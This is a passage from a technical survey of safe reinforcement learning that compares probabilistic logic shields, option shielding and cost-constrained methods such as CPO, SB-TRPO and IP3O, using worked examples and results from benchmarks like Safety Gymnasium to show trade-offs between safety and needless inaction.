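The probabilities here are averages over theories, not the highest value among the plausible ones. Averaging removes one source of overestimated risk but gives up the guarantee of Proposition 4.5. Bengio and colleagues state their new safety result relative to the posterior, not the true world. They recommend cautious margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large.

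Meeting the per-query limit doesn't ensure that the deployment meets A_safe. Suppose the harm H has a 1% chance of happening if the system gives no answers, and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.1. One answer raises the chance only to 1.1%, and a per-query limit slightly above 0.1 allows it. If the increases add up, 50 such answers raise the log-odds by 5 and the chance of H to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues recognise this gap. They say developers must separately check or assume that the guarded system stays within A_safe when its predictions match the posterior exactly. To connect the two limits, a developer has to establish how the effects of single answers combine. The developer could then divide A_safe over a fixed number of answers, either equally or through a risk budget that the system updates as it runs. The paper leaves the details of budgets and changing limits to future work.

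Splitting the overall limit equally among queries would cause the same problem as in the road crossing. If A_safe is 0.5 and there are 50 expected queries, each answer can raise the log-odds by at most 0.01. If every useful answer raises them by 0.1, the system releases no useful answers, although five would fit within the overall limit.

Neither limit guarantees that the system is useful. A system that withholds every answer adds no risk by definition, so it satisfies A_safe however low the designer sets it. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded deployment exceeds A_safe. The argument is that this predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that such predictors are rare. The theorem doesn't count overestimates, though a single one is enough to withhold the answer a user needs and make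 the system useless to them.

The case for usefulness depends on a separate argument that the predictor will be accurate. That argument holds only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and it depends on assumptions that the paper supports informally. An accurate predictor would withhold fewer harmless answers, but even one that matched the posterior exactly would withhold every useful answer if they all exceeded the per-query limit.

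## Probabilistic logic shields: reweighting actions instead of rejecting them

The guardrail at the footbridge rejects the crossing once its risk estimate passes the limit, whether the estimate is 11% or 60%. A filter can instead lower an action's probability in proportion to its estimated risk. At an estimated risk of 60%, a robot equally inclined to wait or cross would cross 29% of the time, whereas the guardrail would always stop it. Yang and colleagues describe this as applying the shield to the policy instead of to individual actions.

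### A car at a red light

Wen-Chi Yang explains the method with a small example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). A self-driving car approaches a red light, with another vehicle to its right. From its sensors, the car estimates that the probability of an obstacle is 0.8 in front, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The designer adds rules written in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities attached. One rule is "if there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.9". Accelerating therefore has a crash risk of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28.

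The safety of a policy in a state is the average safety of its actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them:

$$P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)=\sum_a P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

For the car, the average safety is 0.592. The reweighting formula divides each action's safety by this average and multiplies the action's probability by the result, which gives the shielded policy π⁺.

The last column of the table shows what a filter would do if it rejected every action with a crash risk above 25%.

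| Action | Original probability | Chance of no crash | After reweighting | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Crash risk of the policy | 40.8% | | 23.7% | 9.6% |

Reweighting cuts the crash risk by less than half, and the car still accelerates towards a probable red light almost one time in four. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe in any state. If p is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, the new safety works out as

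$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\mathbb{E}[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

The improvement depends on how much the actions differ in safety. If they are all equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

### Where the learning goes wrong

If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, reweighting gives the same action probabilities as rejecting the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues argue that even then an agent behind a rejecting shield may fail to learn the best policy, because of how it updates its policy.

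Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. After each action, the learner computes a score Ψ for how well things went from there. It makes the action more likely if the score is high and less likely if the score is low. A common way to train behind a rejecting shield draws actions from the filtered policy π⁺, but computes the update as if they came from the unfiltered policy π:

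$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Yang and colleagues replace π with π⁺ inside the logarithm as well, so that the update concerns the policy that actually chose the actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

An agent can learn about one policy from another's actions only if the acting policy sometimes takes every action the other might take. A filter breaks this condition by design, because π gives some probability to actions that π⁺ never takes.

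Suppose the tea robot's filter blocks hurrying. The robot scores 1 after waiting, because it can still set off later, and 2 after walking slowly. The last two columns show the average change in each action's preference, the number that the policy converts into a probability.

| Action | π | π⁺ | Score | Change, matching gradient | Change, mismatched gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry (blocked) | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0 | −0.60 |
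| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.16 | +0.32 |
| Walk slowly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | +0.16 | +0.28 |

The matching gradient moves the robot from waiting towards walking. The mismatched gradient raises its preference for waiting slightly more than its preference for walking, so the filtered robot waits more often, even though walking scores twice as much.

This happens because log π equals log π⁺ plus log Z for every accepted action, where Z is the share of π's probability that the filter accepts. The mismatched update therefore also pushes Z up or down, although changing Z alone has no effect on the filtered robot's return. When scores are positive, this push favours whichever accepted action is already most likely. It fades as the policy learns to propose fewer blocked actions.

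The extra push also averages out to zero if the learner subtracts the filtered policy's average score, 1.2 here, from each score. The scores become −0.2 and 0.8, and the two gradients agree. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the learning algorithm in Yang and colleagues' experiments, subtracts an estimate of this average, so the mismatch should matter less in practice than in the table, though the estimate is never exact.

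Experiments on blocked moves in a strategy game support this. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained PPO agents to harvest resources on maps of four sizes, blocking commands to units the agent couldn't use. With the matching gradient, agents reached a return of 40 on every map. With the mismatched gradient, they reached between 38.5 and about 60, but on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to get there, compared with 18% for the matching gradient. Their policies also changed much more abruptly between updates, which Huang and Ontañón expect to cause problems in harder tasks.

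In the same experiments, an agent that could make any move but lost 1 point for each invalid one became idle. On the smallest map, it found its first reward early in training but ended up making no invalid moves and harvesting nothing. With a penalty of 0.01, it reached the full return of 40 on that map, but no penalty size raised the return above 1 on the larger maps.

Yang and colleagues state that a rejecting shield can't use the matching gradient because the shield isn't differentiable. Huang and Ontañón had already proved otherwise for a finite list of actions. In a given state, the filter either leaves an action's preference unchanged or replaces it with a very large negative constant, and both operations are differentiable. The learner must know whether the filter allows each action in the state, but a system that redraws until an action passes finds this out only for the actions it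 draws. So the mismatch comes from one way of training behind a filter, and engineers can fix it while still rejecting actions outright.

In the tea example, the mismatched update also lowered the robot's preference for hurrying, which it never tried, and this could matter in other states where hurrying is safe. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse a similar effect in agents trained with no filter. In their example, an agent walks down a corridor to a staircase. Trying to descend is useless in the corridor, so the agent learns not to do it. Because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, the agent also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase, before ever reaching it. They prove that the probability of descending there can shrink exponentially with the number of updates.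 Training with the matching gradient avoids this, because blocked actions then contribute nothing to the update.

### Filters that correct a command

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two consistent ways to train robots whose filters replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment and learn the results of the commands it proposes, or treat the filter as part of its policy and compute the gradient through the correction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions the best achievable return is the same either way.

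Computing the gradient through the filter can also lose information. In the earlier wall example, the filter turns commands to drive into the wall at speed 1 and at speed 3 into the same standstill. Changing either command slightly has no effect, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the robot gets no signal to stop pushing. The other approach suffers less because the learner's critic, which estimates returns, smooths over the flat region. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, the loss of information did more harm when the gradient passed through the filter, but adding a penalty for the size of the correction let this approach match or beat the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the action the agent carried out, and not only on the unsafe one it proposed.

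### The safety loss and the convergence claim

When safety is uncertain, reweighting alone doesn't stop a learner from taking risks that earn high rewards. Suppose the car can only accelerate or brake. If accelerating earns a high reward, the learner can raise the original probability of accelerating to 78%, and the car will still accelerate half the time after reweighting. As long as an action has some chance of being safe, the learner can make it arbitrarily frequent by raising its original probability enough.

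Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_{π⁺}(safe|s). It is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as the policy gets less safe. For the reweighted car it is 0.27. The full method, Probabilistic Logic Policy Gradient (PLPG), combines the two parts. Written as the direction in which the parameters should move, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe}\mid s_t)\Big],$$

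where the designer chooses α, the weight of the safety term. PLPG thus trades safety against return at a fixed price and sets no limit on either.

According to the paper's convergence result, PLPG converges to an optimal policy when it has perfect safety information in all states. In that case the safety term disappears and only the matching gradient remains. The proof relies on the policy gradient theorem, which shows that the update points in the right direction. A neural network that follows a correct gradient can still stop at a policy that is only locally best, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. There is no such result for uncertain safety information, which is the case that motivates the method. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the approach to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead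 of a policy. It proves convergence when the learner stores those values in a table or computes them with a linear formula, but leaves the case of neural networks open.

### Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three games. In Stars, the agent must collect stars on a 15-by-15 grid without stepping into fixed fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent must drive around a track without going onto the grass. Each game had an easier and a harder version. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

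They compared PLPG with plain PPO and with PPO behind a rejecting shield. The shielded agents had either perfect sensors or noisy ones with more than 99% accuracy. PLPG used the noisy readings as probabilities, while the rejecting shield rounded them to yes or no. The table gives averages over all six versions, on scales from 0 to 1. The violation figures include all violations since the start of training.

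| Method | Sensors | Return | Violations | Violations in Car Racing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | None | 0.638 | 0.780 | 0.575 |
| Rejection | Perfect | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.755 |
| PLPG | Perfect | 0.643 | 0.338 | 0.190 |
| Rejection | Noisy | 0.618 | 0.552 | 0.665 |
| PLPG | Noisy | 0.683 | 0.325 | 0.175 |

Yang and colleagues report that PLPG's return is 4.8% higher than rejection's with perfect sensors and 6.5% higher with noisy ones. These figures are percentage points on the 0-to-1 scale, and the relative gains are about 8% and 11%. The agents with the rejecting shield were still far from idle, since they earned almost as much as the agents with no shield.

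The easier version of Stars with perfect sensors is the clearest comparison, because the fires don't move and the agent always goes where it intends. Every move is therefore either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, so the two shields block the same moves. Neither agent violated the rule, but the agent trained with the rejecting shield earned a reward of 0.57, while the PLPG agent earned 0.71. This is good evidence that training behind a rejecting shield can reduce reward even when the shield blocks the right actions.

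In Car Racing, the rejecting shield did worse than no shield. Even with perfect sensors, it had 0.755 violations, compared with 0.575 for PPO without a shield. The paper reports this difference as 18%, but the relative increase is almost a third. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed or grip, so a move that looks safe can still take the car off the track. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with such incomplete sensors must take slightly unsafe actions to learn, which the rejecting shield forbids.

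That explanation doesn't fully account for PLPG's success, because with perfect sensors PLPG blocks the same actions outright. By the formula, the safety loss should then also be zero. Yet removing this loss raised PLPG's violations in Car Racing from 0.19 to 0.45. Something other than the stated method must have contributed, perhaps a software detail or chance differences between five runs. The researchers also chose α for each version of each game to minimise violations, while the standard rejecting shield had nothing to tune, so the averages probably overstate the advantage of reweighting.

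Raising α, which puts more pressure on the learner to be safe, can make it both worse at the task and less safe. With noisy sensors, increasing α from 0.1 to 5 lowered the average return from 0.74 to 0.30 and raised violations from 0.35 to 0.60.

### The cost of looking further ahead

The shields in these games evaluated only one or two steps at a time. That can be too few, as it was for the car, and it doesn't limit the risk over a whole run. Chatterji and Acar note that a probabilistic logic shield makes a policy safer in expectation but doesn't guarantee safety at each step.

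The delivery robot example shows that reweighting may reduce risk very little over a run. Each crossing has a safety of 0.98. If the robot crosses the road or waits with equal probability, reweighting lowers the probability of crossing only from 50% to 49.5%, and the risk of an accident over 25 steps from 22.2% to 22.0%. If the robot always crosses, reweighting changes nothing and the risk stays at 39.7%. In both cases the robot avoids freezing but exceeds the 5% limit.

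A designer can make the shield look further ahead by adding rules about how the world may change. When Yang and colleagues tried this in Pacman, the agent needed more sensors to detect distant fires, and ProbLog had to compile the rules into a larger circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the probabilities.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Return | Violations |
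|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – | – |

A shield that looked three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30% and slightly raised the return. But the circuit grows exponentially with the number of steps, and at four steps it took almost half a minute to evaluate. Looking ahead also requires rules that describe how the fires can move, although a main attraction of the method was that it needed no model of the environment's dynamics.

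### Scoring whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* extends Yang and colleagues' shields to cover a longer time horizon without a larger circuit. It applies the reweighting formula to options, which are short programs of behaviour such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The agent chooses an option, follows it until it ends, and then chooses again.

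An option's safety is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option could play out. An option with ten steps that are each 98% safe has a safety of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A shield that looks only one step ahead would rate it 98% safe.

The agent learns these values from experience. After each step it updates its estimate for the current option towards a target:

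$$y=P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big[\beta+(1-\beta)\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big].$$

Here β is the probability that option o ends in the next state s′, and P̂ is the current estimate for the rest of the option. If the step is 98% safe and the option continues with an estimate of 90% for the remainder, the target is 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. The one-step shield supplies the first factor, so the update needs no further logical calculation. The paper proves that if every option ends within N steps, the equation behind this update has exactly one solution, and that applying the update N times to any initial guess gives that solution. The proof assumes exact averages, but the agent estimates them from samples.

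The experiments ran in LogiCity, a simulated grid city, with ten random seeds and 500,000 steps each. The agent had four options, one for driving to the next intersection in each direction, and received a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. During school time, pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger map also had a military zone that the agent had to avoid, so the best safe route was a long detour. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen, to imitate a vehicle's inertia.

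On the smaller map, every method learned a nearly optimal route to the goal, which makes it the fairer test of whether looking further ahead improves safety. Compared with one-step reweighting, option shielding reduced violations by 75% when the agent learned the safety estimates during training, and by 98% when it had learned them in advance.

On the larger map, the agent with one-step reweighting had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The same step-by-step learner also failed without a shield, so the shield doesn't explain the failure. Agents that chose among options did learn to reach the goal, because an agent that moves a whole block at a time finds a distant goal much sooner. Among these agents, shielding reduced violations by 87% compared with no shield when the agent learned the estimates during training, and almost to zero when it had learned them in advance.

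On that map, one safety measure did stop the agent from doing its task. The unshielded agent with options reliably reached the goal, but when the researchers subtracted a penalty for each violation, its return at the end of training was zero at all six penalty sizes, from 0.1 to 1. Option shielding avoided this loss because it makes dangerous routes less likely without penalizing the agent for exploring them.

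The tests assumed correct rules, error-free sensors and a ready-made set of options. Option shielding also assesses each option separately, so, like one-step reweighting, it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. If each road crossing is one option that is 98% safe, the delivery robot can still choose it 25 times. Keeping the total risk below 5% requires a shield that tracks the risk the robot has already taken.

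## Training a policy under a cost limit in Safety Gymnasium

Constrained training is the standard way to make a whole policy safe. The agent learns to maximise its return in a constrained MDP, where the limit applies to the expected total cost of a run rather than to single actions. The agent can therefore choose to take a risk only where it brings a large reward. It can also end up doing nothing because of how it learns.

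### A price on risk

With J_C for the expected total cost and d for its limit, the learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

If the only cost is 1 for an accident that ends the run, and there is no discounting, J_C is the probability of an accident.

Most methods turn this into an ordinary learning problem with a multiplier λ, which is zero or positive:

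$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

This expression is the Lagrangian, and Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of breaking the limit. At a given price, the agent maximises its reward minus λ for each unit of cost. The learner runs the current policy to estimate its cost, improves the policy at the current price, adjusts the price, and starts again. With a step size η, the adjustment is

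$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The penalty per unit of cost rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. OpenAI explained the advantage of this adjustment in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat (2019). If the fine for collisions is fixed, an agent that earns enough per trip may have no incentive to avoid them. In constrained training, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training process adjusts the fine to meet it.

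In the delivery robot example, the run has 25 steps, each crossing carries a 2% accident risk, and the limit on accident risk for the whole run is 5%. The crossings at steps 10 and 20 are worth 50 and the others are worth 10. At the last step, crossing for 10 is worthwhile only if 0.98 × 10 exceeds 0.02λ, so λ must be below 490. A crossing worth 50 is worthwhile whenever λ is below 2,450.

| Price of an accident, λ | Crossings that pay | Risk over the run | Expected return |
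|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 25 | 39.7% | 254 |
| 470 | Steps 10 and 20, then 21 to 25 | 13.2% | 142 |
| Between 490 and 2,450 | Steps 10 and 20 | 3.96% | 97 |
| Above 2,450 | None | 0% | 0 |

At a penalty of exactly 490, the robot takes both valuable crossings, and its expected return after the penalty is the same whether or not it attempts any of the last five. The best plan within the limit takes both valuable crossings, attempts one of the last five with probability 54%, and earns 102. Unlike a per-action limit, a penalty can allow one crossing and rule out another that is equally dangerous but earns less.

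The last row shows needless inaction caused by an oversized multiplier. The update rule corrects this, but slowly. A robot that always crosses exceeds the limit by 34.7 percentage points, while one that never crosses is only 5 points below it, so the multiplier rises about seven times as fast as it falls.

The Lagrange multiplier also tends to oscillate. When it is just above 490, the robot's risk is below the limit, so the multiplier falls. Just below 490, the risk jumps to 13.2% and the multiplier rises again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this oscillation a serious problem with the method. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the learner knows the cost exactly. It proposes a smoother response. Other methods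 give each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network that sets these multipliers can wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general method of this kind to come close to guaranteeing the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that meet the limit and lie within a trust region, which caps how far the action probabilities may move in one update. It also recalculates the multiplier each time, so an outdated penalty weight doesn't carry over. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost.

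The guarantee is loose. After an update, the expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε measures how much the new policy's next action can change the expected cost in the worst state. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which are common settings, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. In practice CPO did much better than that, and in the two simplest tasks it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit.

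In the same experiments, a badly chosen penalty easily made an agent useless. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. It incurred very high costs when the fixed penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when the penalty was 5. In two simpler tasks, a Lagrangian learner that started with a multiplier of 1,000 met the cost limit but lost much of its return.

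### The tasks and what they count as cost

Safety Gymnasium is based on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added robots, tasks and a library of 16 learning algorithms. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals, pushes a box to them, presses buttons or circles inside a boundary. It incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, hits a pillar, knocks a fragile vase or crosses the boundary. In the velocity tasks, a robot receives more reward the faster it moves but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

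According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward for each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, and the robot gets a bonus for arriving. The harder level has ten hazards and ten vases. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and touching a hazard doesn't end it. Researchers usually set the cost limit at 25, so if each step in a hazard costs 1, a robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazards and still count as safe.

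Idleness is easy to recognise because the reward formula gives a robot that never moves a score of zero. A robot with a negative score has, on balance, driven away from its goals.

Ji and colleagues' results include several idle policies. Scores here are fractions of the reward earned by PPO, an unconstrained algorithm, and costs are fractions of the limit of 25. On the easier Goal level with a four-legged robot, CPO scored 0.30 at half the permitted cost. CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with extra terms to damp oscillation, and PCPO, a relative of CPO, both scored 0.00 at a cost of 0.00. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, scored 0.05, also at no cost. CPO's result shows that a better policy existed within the limit, so the other methods did not need to be idle to satisfy it. When the same robot had to press buttons, no method that stayed within the limit scored above 0.02. It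 is not known whether the methods failed on that task or the limit left little reward to earn.

### Demanding only part of the possible improvement

A limit of 25 makes no sense for a robot whose first collision would be a catastrophe. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore sets the limit at zero. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if the agent practically never incurs any. The perfect filter has the same requirement, but the learner has to meet it without a filter or a model of the environment.

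Lagrangian methods have trouble with a cost limit of zero because the cost can never fall below the limit, so the multiplier can never decrease. If the multiplier starts low, the policy may stay unsafe, and if it climbs too high, the agent stays overcautious permanently.

CPO fails in a different way, by avoiding risk too early. Suppose a robot can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, one action collects a reward safely and another may cause harm. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But while the robot is learning, it sometimes takes the risky action, so entering more often would raise the expected cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that in such a case CPO never increases the probability of entering. If the robot starts by entering 20% of the time, it will never earn more than a fifth of the best return, even after it has learned to act safely inside.

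Their method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, asks for less safety progress at each update. Let c\* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy π_k. The next policy is the one with the highest return in that region that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c^*\big),$$

where the designer chooses the safety bias β between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 16, a CPO recovery step goes straight to 16. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO only has to reach 17 and can use the remaining freedom to raise the return. In the room example, this lets the robot work on its behaviour inside instead of just staying out.

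For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest possible value and, if β is below 1, that the return converges to the best available at that cost. They prove the result about return by contradiction. If the policy settled on a lower return, mixing in a little of the best safe policy would raise the return while still making the required cut in cost, so the update would have chosen the mixture or something better. At β = 1, the mixture may not cut the cost enough, so the argument fails.

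The theorem assumes exact calculations, but the practical algorithm estimates two steps, one that improves reward and one that reduces cost. It then blends them, using just enough of the cost step to achieve the required cost reduction. If the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4, reducing the cost by 3 takes a blend of 80% cost step and 20% reward step. This version guarantees improvement only for small enough steps, and it guarantees a higher return only if reducing cost doesn't conflict with increasing reward.

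### Return and safety at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier methods on seven tasks, using the harder navigation levels. They trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. The safe reward is the average return when every episode with a cost counts as zero. The table gives the safe reward, then the safety probability.

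| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Point Goal | Hopper Velocity | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.38 (71%) | 1.6 (68%) | 860 (100%) | 48 (98%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (93%) | −1.3 (86%) | 880 (100%) | −3.8 (99%) |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 0.54 (97%) | −1.2 (88%) | −2.2 (88%) | 4.2 (100%) | −18 (97%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.09 (79%) | 72 (60%) | 1.3 (33%) |
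| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 (86%) | −0.13 (65%) | 1.3 (47%) | 510 (58%) | 18 (57%) |
| CUP, which corrects each update to respect the limit | 7.1 (75%) | −0.01 (47%) | 0.95 (15%) | 1,000 (72%) | 34 (90%) |

The clearest case of needless inaction is Hopper Velocity, where C-TRPO and SB-TRPO were both safe in practically every episode, but C-TRPO earned 4.2 and SB-TRPO earned 860. CPO shows the same pattern in Car Circle, where it was as safe as SB-TRPO but earned an eighth of the safe reward. In videos of the agents, CPO and C-TRPO moved the car back and forth near the centre instead of circling, and their swimmers sometimes stayed in place or went backwards. In Hopper Velocity, however, CPO matched SB-TRPO.

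Point Goal is harder to judge, because CPO was safe in more episodes than SB-TRPO. But CPO's score there was negative, and 14% of its episodes still had a cost. A robot that stayed still outside the hazards would have had a higher score and fewer episodes with a cost.

The update directions support the researchers' explanation. In Car Circle, most of CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that both methods spent much of their training in recovery steps. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to that direction, so they improved the return as well.

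SB-TRPO is still far from the safety it is meant to achieve. In both Goal tasks, about a third of its episodes had a cost. Its safe reward wasn't always the highest either. In Swimmer Velocity, an earlier method, P3O, had a safe reward of 94, almost double SB-TRPO's, and 88% of its episodes were safe. Wagner and colleagues also tried several values of β before choosing one, but ran the other methods on default settings developed for positive cost limits.

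Much of the earlier methods' inaction came from the cost limit of zero. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, C-TRPO's safe reward in Point Goal rose from −2.2 to 1.2 with 66% of episodes safe, close to SB-TRPO's result. But the best limit depends on the task. In Swimmer Velocity, with the limit also raised to 15, CPO and C-TRPO incurred a cost in more than 99% of episodes and had a safe reward near zero.

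### Rewarding caution only up to a point

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) addresses overcaution when the cost limit is positive. In its example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond, and the shortest path runs along the edge, where the robot may fall in. A bonus for keeping the cost low would move the robot away from the water, but if the bonus keeps growing with distance, the robot may never go to the rock.

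Their method, IP3O, uses a penalty that levels off. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is η times

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

With α = 1, lowering the cost from the limit to one unit below it changes f by 0.63. Lowering it from five units below the limit to six changes f by only 0.004, so the agent gains almost nothing from further caution.

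Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O reaches a solution of the constrained problem if η is at least as large as the best multiplier. From the formula, though, the agent appears to stop slightly below the cost limit. If η is twice that multiplier and each extra unit of cost keeps earning the same reward, the agent settles about 0.7α below the limit, which loses little reward compared with standing still. They report that IP3O balances return and safety better than eight earlier methods. At a limit of zero, however, the true cost can never be below the limit, so the penalty never levels off and IP3O simply applies a fixed penalty of η per unit of cost.

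### Rare disasters and accidents during training

The main objection to all methods that limit the expected cost is that a policy can meet the limit and still cause rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. Its average cost is 25, which exactly meets the usual limit in Safety Gymnasium, as does a policy that has a cost of 25 in every episode.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) add in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that a policy can be optimal under such a limit while mixing rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent overcaution. For example, if all the delivery robot's crossings are worth 10, it could choose at random each morning, crossing at all 25 steps with probability 12.6% and otherwise waiting all day. Its overall risk would be 5% and its expected return 24.5, as high as any policy within the limit can achieve. It would stand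 still on about seven days out of eight and have a 39.7% chance of an accident on the other.

One alternative is to limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share α of episodes. For α = 5%, CVaR is 500 for the policy with rare disasters and 25 for the steady one, so a limit of 100 would exclude only the first. A CVaR limit wouldn't stop the delivery robot from drawing lots, because under either plan 5% of its runs end in an accident with a cost of 1 and the rest cost 0, so both plans have the same CVaR.

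The problem also occurs in trained agents. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 training runs with four kinds of constraint in navigation tasks with many hazards, and found that the worst episodes often went far over the limit. In some tasks but not others, the worst episodes could improve without a loss of return. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the rewards and costs of single steps, and its method can use an ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO. A stricter limit need not reduce the return. Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite earlier experiments in which risk-sensitive limits improved even average performance, and their own agent matched or beat existing methods on several Safety Gymnasium tasks.

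A requirement of zero cost with probability one rules out rare disasters by definition, but SB-TRPO's results show that a learner can remain far from meeting it. The requirement also doesn't prevent accidents during training. A Lagrangian learner increases its penalty on cost only after the policy has exceeded the limit. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, the cost spiked when the four-legged robot learned to run, because the penalty rose too slowly. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation, where such accidents do no harm.

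For deployment, they recommend adding safeguards to the trained policy. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise note that engineers often use an external filter to enforce limits that must hold at every step. Combining the two makes sense because a trained policy can learn detours a filter can't plan, and the filter can catch dangerous actions the policy still proposes. Oh and colleagues trained their filtered agents on this benchmark with the filter on from the start. If the filter is added only after training, it may block a route the policy has learned, and the robot could then stop in front of a hazard it had learned to pass.

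## Carrying a risk budget through the run

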